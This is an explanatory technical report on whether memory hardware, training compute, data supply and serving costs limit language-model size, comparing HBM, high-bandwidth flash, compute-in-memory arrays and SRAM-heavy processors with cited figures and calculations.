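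Google has larger scale-up systems. Its TPU 8i, a processor for running models, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. NAND Research reports that a pod of linked TPUs can contain up to 1,152 of them and that each reads its memory at 8,601 gigabytes per second. A full pod therefore has about 332 terabytes of memory and can read all of it in 33 milliseconds, just within Nesov's limit. By his formula, a single pod could serve a model with 332 trillion parameters, more than ten times the 28-trillion target.

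That calculation leaves out the differences in delay between chips in the pod, where a message may have to make up to seven hops. That is fewer than the 16 in a comparable pod with the older layout, but Ma and Patterson warn that delays between chips matter more than bandwidth during decoding, when processors exchange many small messages. The pod certainly has the capacity for such a large model, but it may not run the model quickly.

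Google's training processor, the TPU 8t, has 216 gigabytes of HBM, and Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that a pod of 9,600 has two petabytes. The training state of a 28-trillion-parameter model, about 450 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, would occupy less than a quarter of one pod's memory. Activations would need more, but capacity is no obstacle to training at this size either.

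### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash may soon provide a larger memory alongside HBM. It stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies. SanDisk proposed it, and the memory manufacturer SK hynix later joined the work. Ma and Patterson of Google list it first among four directions for research on inference hardware, because it could offer ten times the capacity of HBM at a similar bandwidth. The table below gives their approximate figures for one stack of each, with the last two rows calculated from those figures.

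| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | under 80 W | 40 W |
| Delay before data arrives | microseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Stacks for 28 trillion 4-bit weights | 28 | 292 |
| Time to read a full stack | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Flash wears out with repeated writing, but a finished model's weights do not change. Ma and Patterson therefore suggest using flash for weights and for slowly changing reference material, such as a collection of web pages, while ordinary DRAM holds the KV cache. They expect this to make much larger mixture-of-experts models affordable. They also expect flash capacity to keep doubling every three years while DRAM growth slows.

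High-bandwidth flash is slow to read in full. Reading a full stack takes 313 milliseconds, so a large batch that used every expert would run at about 10 tokens per second, even with three tokens per pass. A single conversation would be much faster because each token in a model as sparse as Kimi K3 needs less than 4% of the weights, which a full stack could deliver in about 12 milliseconds if the chosen experts were spread evenly across the stacks. High-bandwidth flash therefore suits huge models with few users at a time, as does the flash-based compute-in-memory in IBM and Micron's macro, but it avoids the analog errors.

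High-bandwidth flash is still at an early stage. Recent papers such as *FLINT* (2026) and *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (2026) study how to use it for language models. It will probably arrive too late to matter for the first 28-trillion-parameter model if developers reach that size in 2027, but it would compete directly with compute-in-memory for later ones.

### Why Google's engineers prefer processors near memory

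Ma and Patterson prefer near-memory computing to processing in DRAM for data centres, though they agree that processing in DRAM moves data with less energy. It provides 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for near-memory designs.

Their main reason is that processing in DRAM is harder to program. Programmers have to divide a model into pieces that rarely need to exchange data, one for each memory bank, and each piece can be only 32 to 64 megabytes. With near-memory processors, the pieces can be 16 to 32 gigabytes. The target model's 14 terabytes of weights would make at least 220,000 pieces for processing in DRAM, but only about 440 to 880 for near-memory processors.

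Logic made with DRAM manufacturing methods is slow and power-hungry, and a memory die can tolerate little extra heat. The logic also takes up space that could hold memory. Memory chips with built-in logic sell in smaller numbers than ordinary DRAM and come from fewer suppliers, so each gigabyte costs more. Putting the processor on a separate die avoids these problems and lets the buyer use standard memory.

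Near-memory designs also have difficulties. One version puts the processor in the base die under an HBM stack. It uses a half to a third as much power to move data, but its bandwidth is no higher than ordinary HBM's. Stacking memory and logic more tightly can raise the bandwidth, but it makes the stack harder to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly, since decoding needs little arithmetic.

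Their case against processing in DRAM rests partly on their own experience at Google, for which they give no measurements. They do not compare analog arrays of non-volatile cells, so their case has little bearing on that approach. But processing in DRAM has the most capacity of any form of compute-in-memory today, so their objections weaken the case for the candidate that could otherwise hold a very large model soonest. They are more open to processing in DRAM for phones, where models are smaller and serve one user.

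### SRAM-heavy processors

Compute-in-memory also faces competition for customers who want speed above all. Processors with large amounts of SRAM avoid slow DRAM reads and do their arithmetic with ordinary digital circuits. Cerebras and Groq, which make such processors, had to add external DRAM when models outgrew their chips, but both companies' chips are now used alongside Nvidia's GPUs.

Nvidia introduced the Groq LPX rack in March 2026 as one of three new systems (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026, *Nvidia*). It replaced Rubin CPX, an inference chip that Nvidia had planned to release earlier (Zuhair, *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*). By December Nvidia was shipping the first production racks of Groq 3 LPX, according to MarketBeat. The security company CrowdStrike had moved a decision-making model onto them and cut its running time to 50 milliseconds. Nvidia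 and Cerebras also announced a partnership in which Nvidia's GPUs handle prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 system handles other parts of inference.

SRAM is still a poor place to store a huge model. Google's TPU 8i has an unusually large 384 megabytes of it on each chip, but a full pod of 1,152 chips has only 442 gigabytes, about 3% of what the target's weights need. The weights stay in HBM, and Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* explains that the company chose that amount of SRAM with the KV caches of reasoning models in mind.

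SRAM-heavy processors therefore do little to raise the maximum size of a model, but they could take sales from compute-in-memory. A start-up selling compute-in-memory chips that run small or medium-sized models quickly now has to beat hardware that Nvidia already ships and supports with its own software and sells to its existing customers.

### Shortages and prices

A memory shortage could slow all of this down. According to Ma and Patterson, the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary DRAM fell by nearly half per gigabyte between 2022 and 2025. In 2026, demand pushed up the prices of all memory and storage devices, but Ma and Patterson expect these earlier trends to resume in the long run.

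The shortage has already given chip designers a reason to economise on memory. Larry Carvalho, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026), argues that companies using memory efficiently can grow without waiting for suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Google kept the older HBM3E for its eighth-generation TPUs, apparently to lower costs and get more working chips.

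Existing hardware has also become more expensive to rent. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing long rentals of Hopper processors (the generation that includes the H100) had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Rates for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction, according to Observer. These increases reflect demand for computing power in general, so we can infer little from them about how much of the problem is memory. But they do mean that a developer who wants three racks for each copy of a model has to outbid others who could use those racks to run several smaller models.

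Still, high prices limit how many copies of a model a company can run more than they limit the model's size. Storing one copy of a 28-trillion-parameter model, plus an equal amount of memory for caches, takes the HBM of 98 Rubin GPUs. A company that already operates tens of thousands of GPUs can set that many aside for a model it values highly. The memory shortage would be a bigger obstacle to serving the model to millions of people, which would take many copies.

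A shortage doesn't automatically help compute-in-memory either. Samsung's and SK hynix's designs need DRAM, and the IBM and Micron macro needs flash, whose price has also risen. High prices would benefit a technology that holds more weights on each wafer, but existing compute-in-memory chips don't yet hold more, as the earlier density comparisons showed.

### Models that nobody outside can measure

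Nesov bases his figure of 10 trillion parameters for 2026 on the computing power he thinks was available for training. He suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is probably about this size, but Anthropic has not published its size, so outsiders cannot check the estimate against it. If Mythos 5 had only 3 trillion parameters, that would suggest developers build smaller models than his method predicts. The memory limits would stay the same, because they depend only on the hardware.

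The formula is therefore much better evidence of what companies could serve than of what they will build. Even Lynley, whose employer d-Matrix sells a rival to HBM, concedes that HBM could already hold the large models of the past and "just couldn’t feed them fast enough". Nesov's calculation accounts for that problem, and Rubin's faster memory eases it.

The largest model with a published size has a tenth as many parameters as two GB200 racks can serve. Closed models may have narrowed that gap, but Nesov himself finds that the largest models of 2026 do not fill the available racks at his assumed proportion of active parameters. From 2028, he expects training compute to be a tighter limit than memory.

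## The case that cost and data set model size

A developer with enough memory for 28 trillion parameters still has to decide whether a model of that size is worth the money. The developer has to pay for the training run, find enough text to train on, and pay for every answer the model gives. On this view, cost and the supply of text determine how large models become, and memory is only one of the costs.

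### The training budget

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter on its way through the network, and backpropagation takes about four more. For Kimi K2, with 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

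With the same compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. Researchers use scaling laws to find the best balance. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token). Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give the standard form:

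L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If C is fixed, D equals C ÷ 6N, so a larger N shrinks the second term but enlarges the third. The loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β ÷ (α + β)). Because α and β are about equal, the best N and the best D both grow with the square root of C.

DeepMind researchers published this result in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla, and developers took from it a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. A 2020 scaling law had favoured larger models and less data. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the change as a correction of the earlier law's coefficients.

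Ten times as many active parameters therefore need ten times as many tokens and 100 times the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, although data on closed models are scarce after early 2025. A hundredfold increase takes about 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth and 3.3 years at fourfold.

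Growth may slow before then. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the total, and a hundredfold increase takes 4.2 years if compute triples every year.

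These waiting times apply to a developer that starts from its own largest run. They matter less for the 28-trillion-parameter target, because the baseline, Kimi K3, comes from Moonshot, which has less compute than its American rivals. Nesov estimates a leading company's 2026 pretraining run at about 430 times the compute used for Kimi K2. If he is right, the richest developers already have enough compute to train a much larger model than Moonshot's.

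### Why models shrank after GPT-4

Developers have not always used extra compute to train models with more parameters. In his December 2024 article, Erdil gave four reasons why the leading models had become smaller than GPT-4.

He listed the surge in demand first. Before 2023, developers chose the model size that reached a given level of ability with the least training compute. Once millions of people were using the models, serving them became a large part of the cost, so it made sense to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule suggests. Meta used far more compute to train Llama 3 70B than Llama 2 70B but kept the model the same size. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, nearly 900 per parameter.

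Developers also turned to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, a company's largest model may not be one it sells.

His second reason was the switch from the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's, which moved compute from parameters to data. The third was reasoning. A model that generates ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees has to generate them quickly and cheaply, which favours a small model. The last was synthetic data, which is training text generated by AI models. Producing good synthetic text takes a lot of compute, so a developer can spend more on training without enlarging either the model or the dataset.

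Serving costs affect a model's design as well as its size. *Kimi K2* has 64 attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another), half as many as the similar DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot found that doubling the number would lower the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2% but increase the arithmetic for inference on a 128,000-token text by 83%.

Erdil did not expect models to go on shrinking, because the change of scaling law could happen only once, very small models have limits however good their data, and better hardware makes larger models cheaper to run. He also expected spending on inference to grow more slowly than it had just after GPT-4. That now looks doubtful, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Published model sizes still rose that year, so heavy demand does not always make models smaller, and it also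 brings in money for bigger ones.

### Five per cent a year

The research firm Omdia estimates in *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after increasing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Its analyst Alexander Harrowell links the slowdown to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines and calculators. A model that can call a program on a cheap ordinary processor needs to do less work on an expensive GPU.

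At 5% a year, models would have grown by 28% in five years, and a tenfold increase would take 47 years. But the rate depends heavily on which model counts as the largest of 2021. Alibaba's M6-10T, trained that year as a demonstration, is still more than three times the size of Kimi K3. GPT-3, the best-known large model at the start of 2021, is one-sixteenth the size of K3. Omdia's announcement does not name the models behind the 5% figure.

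Omdia's 5% figure also came out in May 2026, two months before Kimi K3, which is 2.8 times the size of its year-old predecessor. That is only one year's growth at one company, but it makes 5% a poor guide to future growth. Omdia's explanation may still be right for many closed models.

### More experts for the same arithmetic

The formula for training compute uses active rather than total parameters, so adding experts barely raises the compute required. The table shows three ways to make Kimi K3 ten times larger, assuming that training tokens grow in proportion to active parameters.

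| Way of reaching 28 trillion | Active parameters | Total ÷ active | Training compute | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge everything tenfold | 1.04 trillion | 27 | 100 times K3's | 2.9 years |
| Raise active parameters 3.2-fold and add experts | 330 billion | 85 | 10 times K3's | 1.4 years |
| Only add experts | 104 billion | 270 | About the same | None |

The models in the lower rows may need somewhat more compute than the table shows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that a model with more experts should have more training tokens per active parameter.

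Adding experts also improves a model less than enlarging the whole model does. In small experiments for *Kimi K2*, Moonshot kept the number of active experts at 8 and varied the total. It called the ratio of total to active experts sparsity. Compared with a model with a sparsity of 48, reaching a loss of 1.5 took 1.69 times as much compute at a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times as much at 16, and 1.15 times as much at 32.

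Each doubling of the number of experts was thus equivalent to using about 1.2 times the compute. If that held well beyond a sparsity of 64, the highest Moonshot tried, ten times as many experts would be equivalent to about twice the compute. Training compute ordinarily grows that much in five or six months. This is a long extrapolation from experiments that used thousands of times less compute than Kimi K2, but it suggests that very cheap memory would be useful to developers without transforming their models.

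Moonshot chose a sparsity of 48 for Kimi K2, even though 64 gave a lower loss, because more experts complicated the infrastructure. Kimi K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and 13% fewer active ones. Moonshot raised the sparsity to 56 for Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the company credited the sparser design, among other changes, with making training about 2.5 times as efficient.

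### What memory changes

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied how a memory limit affects this choice by training mixture-of-experts models with different sizes and proportions of idle experts. When they fixed the training compute and let the total number of parameters vary, the best models had more total parameters, fewer active ones and as many idle experts as possible. When they also fixed the total, as a memory limit would, the best proportion of idle experts was lower, and it fell further as compute increased. A developer short of memory should therefore use a larger share of the model's parameters for each token, while one with plenty should build a larger and sparser model.

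The advantage of sparse models did not carry over to reading comprehension, where Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same training loss. The researchers suspect that sparser models do too little arithmetic per token, and they found that step-by-step reasoning helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones.

A count of arithmetic operations leaves out delays that occur on real clusters. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to about 150 training runs at Amazon. The sparsest model in their range was always the best when judged by arithmetic alone, with up to 98.5% of its parameters idle for any one token. But on 512 GPUs, the sparsest models took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse. The GPUs lost time sending tokens to one another's experts and multiplying many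 small matrices instead of a few large ones. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar obstacles, including reading expert weights from memory and having experts that receive too few tokens to work efficiently.

Sarkar and colleagues then searched for the model with the lowest predicted loss that a given cluster could train in a given time. The best designs left between 91.5% and 96.3% of their parameters idle, or 12 to 27 total parameters for every active one. Kimi K3 has 27, at the upper end of that range. To test the method, they trained four designs with up to 250 billion parameters, and the designs ranked in the predicted order for hardware efficiency.

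Memory hardware could still influence model size by letting each processor hold more experts. A cluster would then need fewer messages and could train a sparser model efficiently. Linking more GPUs together could also make sparser models efficient to train, without compute-in-memory. The Amazon team's servers linked 8 GPUs each, and spreading experts over more GPUs stopped helping beyond a single server. A rack that links 72 GPUs makes that limit much higher. Better software might help too, since the team used a fairly basic training program and says that improving it could change the best design.

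### The supply of text

The amount of text needed to train a 28-trillion-parameter model depends on how heavily the developer overtrains it. If the model had 1.04 trillion active parameters, it would need about 21 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, not many more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. But Moonshot trained K2 on about 475 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the larger model would need nearly 500 trillion tokens, about two and a half times the 200 trillion unique tokens that Nesov assumes developers can find.

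Developers can show a model the same text more than once, but large sparse models benefit less from this. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters and total tokens, but varied how many tokens were unique. The smallest dense models, with 80 million parameters, could be trained on eight repetitions of the data with little harm. Mixture-of-experts models with 80 million active parameters got noticeably worse at four repetitions, and by 32 they had fallen behind the dense models.

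The damage depended on total parameters rather than active ones. A dense model with 200 million parameters responded to repetition about as strongly as mixture-of-experts models with 158 to 244 million total parameters but only 80 million active. Jha and colleagues found that the assignment of tokens to experts settles early in training, so each expert repeatedly sees the same small share of the text and memorises it.

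This result is awkward for a developer with cheap memory, because training the parameters that add little arithmetic still takes fresh text. The problem is less severe than one would expect from the figure of 32. Repeating 200 trillion tokens two and a half times would stay below the four repetitions that clearly did harm, although repetition harmed larger and sparser models sooner. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, allowed mixture-of-experts models to beat dense ones even at more than 64 repetitions. No method worked as well as unique text, and the largest model in the study had only 8.5 billion parameters.

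Rephrasing is another way to get more training data from a limited supply of text. For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot had a language model rephrase factual articles in different styles and tested the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model trained once on each of ten rephrasings answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original text. Moonshot rephrased its large collections at most twice, and describes the risk of introducing errors as an open problem.

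### Reasoning instead of size

A developer can also spend its money on letting a smaller model think for longer. Generating a token takes about 2 × N operations, so for the cost of one answer from a large model, a model a tenth of its size can make ten attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A small model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It would outperform a model ten times its size that has a 30% chance of success and gets only one attempt.

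Roberts and colleagues added this effect to the Chinchilla law and looked for the best model under fixed budgets for both training and inference. On all eight of their tasks, the best model was much smaller than Chinchilla's and trained on many more tokens. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters and about 27 attempts succeeded 50% of the time. The best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters, so the budget allowed about two attempts, and it succeeded 27% of the time.

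All the models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about models tens of thousands of times larger. Its measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only when something can pick out the right attempt, such as a test suite for code. The study's formula for compute counts arithmetic, so for a mixture-of-experts model it would penalise active parameters and ignore the memory that idle experts occupy. Repeated attempts are therefore a better argument for few active parameters than for few total parameters.

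Erdil made a similar comparison at the scale of leading models. He estimated that 2024 hardware could serve a 100-trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 tokens per second for about $3,000 per million output tokens, 50 times the price of the original GPT-4. At that price, using the model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person, so he guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. He called this speculation. Newer racks have since made large models faster to serve.

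He also said that small models may lose track of a long piece of work or miss patterns needed to solve harder problems, so larger models gain more as inference budgets grow. Cheaper inference would then favour larger models. Compute-in-memory could help bring this about, but only if it lowers the cost of running a whole language model, including the parts its arrays do not handle.

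## Does it save energy and time on large language models?

Compute-in-memory can save a lot of energy when a language model serves one conversation at a time and all its weights fit in the arrays. The saving shrinks as more users share each read of the weights, and with some arrays it disappears. The saving also does not extend to attention, which takes up more of the work as conversations grow longer. Most of the evidence comes from single arrays and simulations, because the analog chips built so far are much too small for a large language model.

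### Energy per operation

The usual measure of efficiency is TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt. A chip with 1 TOPS/W performs one operation per picojoule. Each use of a weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so dividing 2 by the TOPS/W figure gives the energy per use in picojoules. Narayanan and colleagues collected figures for six chips with 8-bit inputs, including their own flash macro.

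| Memory | TOPS/W | Picojoules per use of a weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND flash, IBM and Micron | 4.2 | 0.48 |
| NOR flash, 2022 chip | 5.2 | 0.38 |
| Phase-change memory, HERMES | 9.76 | 0.20 |
| Phase-change memory, IBM chip in Nature | 20 | 0.10 |
| Resistive memory, 2025 chip | 20.7 | 0.10 |
| SRAM, 16 nm digital macro | 62.84 | 0.03 |

Nvidia rates its B200 GPU at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 1,000 watts, which is 4.5 TOPS/W, or about 9 with 4-bit numbers. The analog arrays combine 8-bit inputs with weights that are accurate to 3 or 4 bits at best, so it is fair to compare them with a GPU figure somewhere between 4.5 and 9. On that basis, the flash macro does not exceed the GPU's peak efficiency, and the best analog arrays are about two to five times as efficient as the GPU.

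A GPU operates far below that peak when it generates an answer for one user, and this is where compute-in-memory has the most room to improve on it. *CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 produced 1.34 tokens per joule with Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. Each token takes about 14 billion operations, so the GPU achieved roughly 0.02 TOPS/W, less than a hundredth of its rated 2.8.

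The figures for the arrays also leave out a lot. Narayanan and colleagues measured the power of their flash macro while it repeated a few multiplications in a loop, at a fast setting with precision equivalent to 3-bit weights. A working system would also use energy to move results between macros and to perform all the model's computations other than multiplying by fixed weights.

The SRAM figure excludes the energy for reloading weights, according to a note to the researchers' table. It also depends heavily on precision. The title of the paper on the macro gives 444 TOPS/W, seven times the 8-bit figure, presumably for calculations with fewer bits.

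Differences in manufacturing make such comparisons even harder. Sze and Emer describe CiMLoop, a tool that can model several designs as if they used the same manufacturing process, memory cells and converters. Its estimates come within 8% of the values designers reported for real chips. Sze and Emer warn that trade-offs between efficiency, speed, density and accuracy reduce the gains over conventional hardware.

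### How batching narrows the gap

Batching spreads the energy for reading a weight over many requests, while an array whose weights stay in place only has to multiply:

conventional energy per use = (energy to read a weight ÷ batch) + energy to multiply

array energy per use = energy of the array's own multiplication

*RPU* cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E, so reading a 4-bit weight takes 13.8 picojoules. Lemieux and Overton's figure of 0.21 picojoules is a reasonable choice for the conventional multiplication. It covers only a 16-bit multiplication itself, but it is close to the 0.22 picojoules per use implied by the B200's 4-bit rating, which covers the whole GPU.

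The two sides are equal when the batch is

read energy ÷ (array energy − conventional multiplication energy)

For the flash macro, that is 13.8 ÷ (0.476 − 0.21), or about 52. If the array's multiplication takes less energy than the conventional one, the advantage never disappears but levels off at the ratio of the two multiplication energies.

| Array | Advantage at batch 1 | At batch 10 | At batch 100 | In very large batches |
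|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND flash | 29 times | 3.3 times | None | Worse than conventional from a batch of about 52 |
| NOR flash | 36 times | 4.1 times | None | Worse from about 79 |
| HERMES | 68 times | 7.7 times | 1.7 times | About equal |
| Resistive memory | 145 times | 16 times | 3.6 times | Levels off at 2.2 times |

The flash macro's break-even point depends heavily on the assumed energy of a conventional multiplication. It rises from 52 to about 430 if that energy is 0.44 picojoules, the figure implied by the B200's 8-bit rating, and would fall to 29 if digital multiplication took no energy. The advantage at batch 1 hardly changes, because reading the weight accounts for nearly all the conventional energy there.

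Mixture-of-experts models suit compute-in-memory better than dense models do, because each expert processes only a fraction of the batch. Kimi K3 needs a batch of about 2,900 to give each expert an average of 52 tokens. Running a very sparse model on flash arrays could therefore save energy even in a fairly busy data centre, if the arrays could hold the model.

Whole-system simulations show the same narrowing. Chong and colleagues designed CHIPSMORE, a set of chiplets that stores fixed weights in analog resistive memory and weights that change between tasks in digital SRAM arrays. They simulated it running Mistral-7B at 8 bits, with a 4,096-token prompt and a 4,096-token answer.

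| Requests at once | H100, tokens per joule | CHIPSMORE, tokens per joule | Energy advantage | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 36.24 | 27 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 3.40 | 64.73 | 19 times | 1.8 times |

Going from one request to four cut the energy advantage by almost a third, and the comparison doesn't cover the much larger batches that data centres often use. A GPU also wastes energy in ways the simple formula leaves out. Reading Mistral-7B's weights at the HBM3E rate should take about 0.2 joules, but the H100 used about 0.75 joules per token. A more efficient conventional processor could save part of that difference without computing in memory.

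The same comparison includes H2-LLM, a proposed near-memory design that bonds processors to DRAM. It produces 10 tokens per joule for one request and 28 for four. CHIPSMORE produces 3.6 times as many tokens per joule as H2-LLM for one request and 2.3 times as many for four, a far smaller advantage than it has over the GPU.

In the simulated system, the network of routers that connects the arrays uses the most power. The routers also do the arithmetic for attention, so only part of that power goes to communication. Still, once the weights stay in place, making the arrays more efficient saves only a small part of the remaining energy.

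### Attention and the KV cache

Analog systems normally perform attention with digital circuits because the KV cache changes with every token, according to *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026). CHIPSMORE, for instance, keeps the cache in SRAM and in DRAM on the same chiplets as its resistive arrays.

This limits the saving for long conversations. Llama 3 70B has 35 gigabytes of weights at 4 bits, and a conversation of 128,000 tokens adds 43 gigabytes of cache. For a single conversation, a GPU has to read all 78 gigabytes for each token, and arrays that held all the weights would remove less than half of that reading. In a batch of ten such conversations, each one's share of the weights is 3.5 gigabytes, so the arrays would remove less than 8% of the reading.

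CHIPSMORE slows down as conversations get longer. With Mistral-7B, one request at a time and a small set of task-specific weights loaded, its simulated speed fell from 2,162 tokens per second in the shortest test to 319 in the longest. Attention took more work, and the cache no longer fitted in the fastest memory.

Some researchers want to put the cache in analog arrays anyway. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated how noise in the cache would affect nine language models. Average perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 11.06 without noise to 33.91 with it. Noise affected small models most. Perplexity rose from 12.35 to 80.98 for Qwen3 0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, and from 6.87 to 11.20 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

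The damage depended on which tokens the noise affected. Language models attend heavily to the first tokens, even when these carry little meaning, and to the most recent ones. Feng and colleagues therefore kept the first 8 and the latest 120 tokens in digital memory and left the rest of the cache in analog arrays. Average perplexity fell to 11.95. They estimate that this uses 3% more energy and takes 4% more time than keeping the whole cache in analog arrays.

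The method also helped with mathematics. At a simulated chip temperature of 100 °C, where noise is severe, Qwen3-8B solved 42.7% of a set of school-level problems with an unprotected cache and 80.2% with a protected one. Feng and colleagues fitted their noise model to measurements from hundreds of real chips but did not run the language models on those chips.

Repeated writes also wear out the memory cells. If an array stores a new conversation in the same cells every ten seconds, each cell reaches 100,000 writes in under 12 days and 100 million in about 32 years. Published endurance figures for phase-change and resistive memory span that whole range, so the idea may be practical only with the more durable cells.

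### Models larger than the chip

When a model is too large to fit in the arrays, they spend time reloading weights. *RCW-CIM* (Guo, Chang and Su, 2026) presents a digital SRAM design intended to hide that time by dividing each calculation into two phases. The macro first copies a group of weights into latches next to its adder tree. It then multiplies with those copies while new weights overwrite the originals.

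This overlap reduced the computing time for decoding with Llama 2 7B by 21.59%. Guo and colleagues also moved softmax and normalisation, two operations that come between the large matrix multiplications, into the arrays. That cut the remaining computing time by 69.17%.

Neither change makes the external DRAM faster. The model's 4-bit weights occupy about 3.4 gigabytes, and two channels of DDR5-6400 memory deliver about 102 gigabytes per second. This limits the design to about 30 tokens per second, however fast the arrays work. RCW-CIM's reported speed is 26.87 tokens per second, already close to that limit.

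The gap is even larger for energy. At the 42.3 TOPS/W that Guo and colleagues report, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.0003 joules. Ordinary DDR memory uses about 20 picojoules per bit in Lemieux and Overton's table, so fetching the weights takes about 0.5 joules, well over a thousand times as much. Doubling the efficiency of the arrays would therefore save almost no energy for a single conversation.

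Prefill benefits more. Guo and colleagues reordered the work for a 1,024-token prompt, which reduced weight updates inside the chip by 87.6%, DRAM traffic by 51.6% and computing time by about half. Their reported prefill time of 4.2 milliseconds probably refers to one token, because a 1,024-token prompt should take about 4 seconds at the chip's 3.28 trillion operations per second.

Guo and colleagues say the chip was fabricated on a 22-nanometre process but do not explain how they tested it, so some or all of the performance figures may come from simulation.

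Reloading would be much worse for the 28-trillion-parameter target model. Even if it used only 4% of its weights for each token, it would have to fetch about 560 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

### Tests of commercial chips

The American company GSI Technology makes an SRAM chip called the APU, which can do arithmetic in its memory arrays. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the physical chip in *Characterizing and Optimizing Realistic Workloads on a Commercial Compute-in-SRAM Device*. Most of the team worked at universities, but one member worked for GSI, so the study was not fully independent.

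The APU has 2 million one-bit processors and performs up to 25 trillion 8-bit additions per second on 60 watts, or about 0.4 TOPS/W. That is far below the figures for single macros, but it is for a whole chip, and one made on an old 28-nanometre process. The same table puts Nvidia's A100 at about 0.2 TOPS/W.

Zhang and colleagues used the chip for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and gives the best matches to a language model. The system represents each passage as a vector and compares it with the question's vector. In the largest test, the collection was 200 gigabytes and its vectors took up 2.4 gigabytes.

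The APU used 54 to 118 times less energy for the search than an Nvidia A6000 GPU and was about as fast. It was also 4.8 to 6.6 times faster than a conventional server processor. But the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran on a separate GPU in every case. Users therefore saw the first word of an answer only 5% faster than with the server processor for the smallest collection, and 1.75 times as fast for the largest.

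Zhang and colleagues also used simulated HBM in place of the board's DRAM, because the DRAM reads at only 23.8 gigabytes per second. With the simulated HBM, loading the vectors of the largest collection took 6 milliseconds of the 84-millisecond search. Loading them from the board's DRAM would take about 100 milliseconds, which would roughly double the total search time.

Results also depended heavily on programming. The APU can combine values in different registers quickly, but combining values within one register is about ten times slower. The search took 539 milliseconds before Zhang and colleagues rearranged the data to avoid this, and 84 milliseconds afterwards. In a separate set of standard programs, the optimised chip beat a multi-threaded processor on tasks such as matching strings and counting words, but matrix multiplication benefited much less. Since matrix multiplication makes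 up most of a language model's work, the APU's search speed is weak evidence of how well it would run such a model.

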